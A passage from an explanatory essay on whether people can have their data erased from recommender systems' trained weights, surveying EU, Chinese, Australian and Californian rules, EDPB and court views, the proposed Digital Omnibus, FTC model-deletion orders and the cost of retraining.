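As Trattner notes, neither Article 27 nor Article 38 creates a general right to a full reset. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend that minors be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms meet their duty to protect minors. A platform could probably follow this advice without deleting the earlier data, by using a date cut-off that never expires.

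The Commission is also working on a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that may cover unfair personalisation. The Act was still in preparation in mid-November 2026, when Trattner argued that it should prevent later behaviour from undoing explicit removals.

China already has a more specific rule. Since March 2022, its provisions on algorithmic recommendations have required services to let users turn off personalised recommendations and select or delete the tags used to target them. If Hanna lived there, she would have a legal right to remove "weight loss". But this right applies to tags, so a service could delete hers and still base its recommendations on her 200 views.

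Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Australia's government is moving ahead with a plan to make social media algorithms opt-in. Meta and other companies reply that people say they prefer feeds without algorithms but then use them less. Hutchinson thinks this lower use might be good for society. For Hanna, the plan could mean a feed with fewer videos from strangers, but switching off a recommender doesn't erase what it has learned.

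### Are trained weights personal data?

The GDPR applies to a model if its weights contain personal data, and Hanna can then try to use her right to erasure against it. Otherwise, she has no such right over the model, however much the platform learned from her.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store personal data. On this view, people have rights over what goes into such a model and what comes out, but not over the model itself. Five months later, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected any blanket answer. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reproduce that data.

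The Board considers a model anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant: that anyone could extract personal data about the people it was trained on, and that queries could produce such data, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the company "or another person" is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include the cost, the time needed and who has access to the model. The company must provide evidence that the model is anonymous, not merely assert it.

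The Board names membership inference as one of the risks, which makes the earlier experiments legally relevant but not decisive. A platform has the access that the stronger attacks require, but it may not be reasonably likely to use one on Hanna.

The Board also says that a model designed to provide information about the people in its training data can't be anonymous. A recommender with a separate embedding for each user ID seems to fit this description, because its purpose is to predict what those particular people will like. The embedding of a popular fasting video is much harder to classify, because thousands of people have shaped it and none of its numbers comes from Hanna alone.

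Even for models that contain personal data, the opinion does not impose a duty to unlearn. The Board lists unlearning among the safeguards, beyond what the law already requires, that can help a company justify its use of data. Another is honouring erasure requests that don't meet the conditions of Article 17.

In February 2025, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, accepted that people can have rights over a model containing personal data. It also accepted that cost or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request to exercise those rights.

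The Court of Justice has since made the answer depend more on who holds the data. In September 2025, in a case between the EU's data protection supervisor and its bank resolution board, it held that data whose names have been replaced by codes aren't necessarily personal for everyone who receives them. By the same reasoning, a recommender's weights might be personal data for a platform that can link a user number to Hanna, but not for a stranger who downloads a copy without user embeddings. This is an extrapolation, because the Court wasn't considering trained models.

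Courts have reached opposite conclusions on a similar question in copyright. In November 2025, London's High Court held that the weights of an image generator were not a copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later, a court in Munich held that a language model's weights contained copies of song lyrics that the model could reproduce. A recommender seldom reproduces anything as recognisable as song lyrics, and neither ruling decides what counts as personal data.

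Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, changed California's definition of personal information to specify that it can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting personal information. If someone enters Hanna's user number into the recommender and gets back a high probability that she will finish a fasting video, that prediction looks like personal information, since the California Consumer Privacy Act also covers inferences used to build a profile of someone. A list of popular running videos produced for a new user does not look like personal information.

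But the bill didn't rewrite the deletion right, so a platform could still argue that the right covers only what it collected from Hanna, or that training has aggregated her data with everyone else's. There seems to be no ruling on either argument.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It included a narrower definition of personal data, under which the same information could be personal for one company and not for another. The EU's data protection authorities objected that the definition went further than the case law, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

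National governments agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, according to Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, netzpolitik.org, 2026). The two institutions then have to negotiate, so none of these changes to the GDPR is law yet. Parliament approved a separate part of the package, on the EU's AI Act, in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

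One proposed change comes close to a rule about erasing data from weights. It covers special categories of data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, that end up in an AI model despite the company's efforts to avoid them. Under the Commission's wording, which the Council of European Dentists reproduced in a February 2026 document (CED, 2026), a company that finds such data in a training set or model would have to remove them. If this took disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to prevent the model from using the data to produce outputs or disclosing them to others.

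The Commission gave removal that would require re-engineering the model as an example of disproportionate effort, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Removing data from most neural recommenders could fit that description. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, was stricter, requiring that erasure be technically impossible or take "manifestly" disproportionate effort. The Council also wanted companies to document their assessment and monitor whether the protection works. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, recommends applying the duty over a model's whole life.

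In practice, shielding data would probably mean filtering the model's output and leaving its weights alone.

The rule might not cover Hanna. It's unclear whether diet videos reveal anything about her health. The exception is also for sensitive data that a model picks up incidentally, whereas a recommender learns people's interests on purpose. The Council's June draft excluded data necessary for the purpose of the processing, so a platform that uses such data deliberately would need another legal ground, such as explicit consent. The duty also starts when the company identifies the data, whether or not Hanna makes a request.

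Another amendment would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. In *AI*, the privacy group noyb calls the Council's version a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it involves AI. Rudl describes it more cautiously, as permission that still rests on the existing rules and includes a right to object. noyb's description seems too strong for the June draft, under which a person's interests could still outweigh the company's, although noyb is responding to the later text.

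Noyb is more convincing when it says that references to existing safeguards add little, since people would have the right to object anyway. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* adds that this right becomes largely theoretical after training, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from the model. That is a little too pessimistic, since fully retraining the model without that person's data does remove it.

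### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can require companies to delete whole models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, did this in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app. According to the FTC, Everalbum had misled users about whether face recognition was switched on and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

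In 2022, the FTC alleged that WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected children's data without their parents' permission through Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. WW and Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

In these cases, the FTC alleged that the companies had broken the law when they obtained or used the data, and it wanted to stop them from profiting from that. No user had asked to be removed from a model, and nobody had to work out how much one person had contributed. The cases therefore don't show that people can have their data removed from a model, though they are sometimes cited that way. If Hanna's app collected her views lawfully and she later changed her mind, these orders give her no right to anything similar.

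A 2023 settlement over Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is closer to her situation. The FTC accused Amazon of failing to fully delete children's data when parents asked. The settlement bars Amazon from using voice recordings and location data covered by deletion requests to create or improve its products. Keeping deleted data out of future training is easier than removing what a model has already learned from it.

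European regulators have comparable powers. The EDPB states that if a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model. The regulator has to consider whether erasure is proportionate and whether retraining would be enough. It can weigh the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the cost and the amount of data involved. One person's 200 views would be a very weak reason to erase a recommender that serves millions.

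If a company can show that the finished model is anonymous, the Board considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. The regulator can still act against the training.

### Should erasure reach the weights?

If the right to erasure covered only the database, a platform could train on Hanna's views within the hour, delete them when she asks, and keep whatever it gained from the training. Her right would cover less if the platform trained faster. It would also be odd for the law to protect a fact stored in a table but not the same fact when someone can recover it from a model's weights. The Board similarly writes that information can relate to a person even in a form that only software can read.

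A rule based on averages would give the least protection to people with unusual interests, which also weakens the objection that one person hardly matters.

The main argument on the other side is cost, and *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, a legal commentary on the Board's opinion, notes that erasure from a model may be technically complex. A platform with 100 million users, of whom one in 10,000 asks for erasure each year, would receive about 27 requests a day. If a full retraining takes a day and the platform retrains for each request, it would need about 27 times the computing power it uses to train one model continuously. If it retrains once a month instead, each run would cover more than 800 requests.

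Cost is a good argument against requiring companies to erase people's data from a model's weights immediately, but a much weaker one against requiring it eventually. Companies that already retrain from scratch every week or month could leave erased data out of the next run at almost no extra cost.

Proving that a model has forgotten something is harder, because no one can tell from the weights alone. A duty that regulators can't check would favour companies willing to make false claims. Regulators could more easily require a procedure, such as retraining without the erased data, and inspect the training records, though a company could forge them.

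Hanna's own feed would also barely change, so a regulator's time might be better spent checking that platforms delete histories, cached embeddings and copies held by advertisers. This seems right for most of what she watched.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the law treats different parts of a model differently. A platform can find and delete the embedding tied to Hanna's user number as easily as her record, so there is little reason to delay deleting it. A deadline for the next full retraining would be more realistic for the shared weights than immediate unlearning, perhaps with faster action for items that only a few people have watched. Most of the burden would fall on platforms that have updated the same model for years and would have to retrain from scratch.
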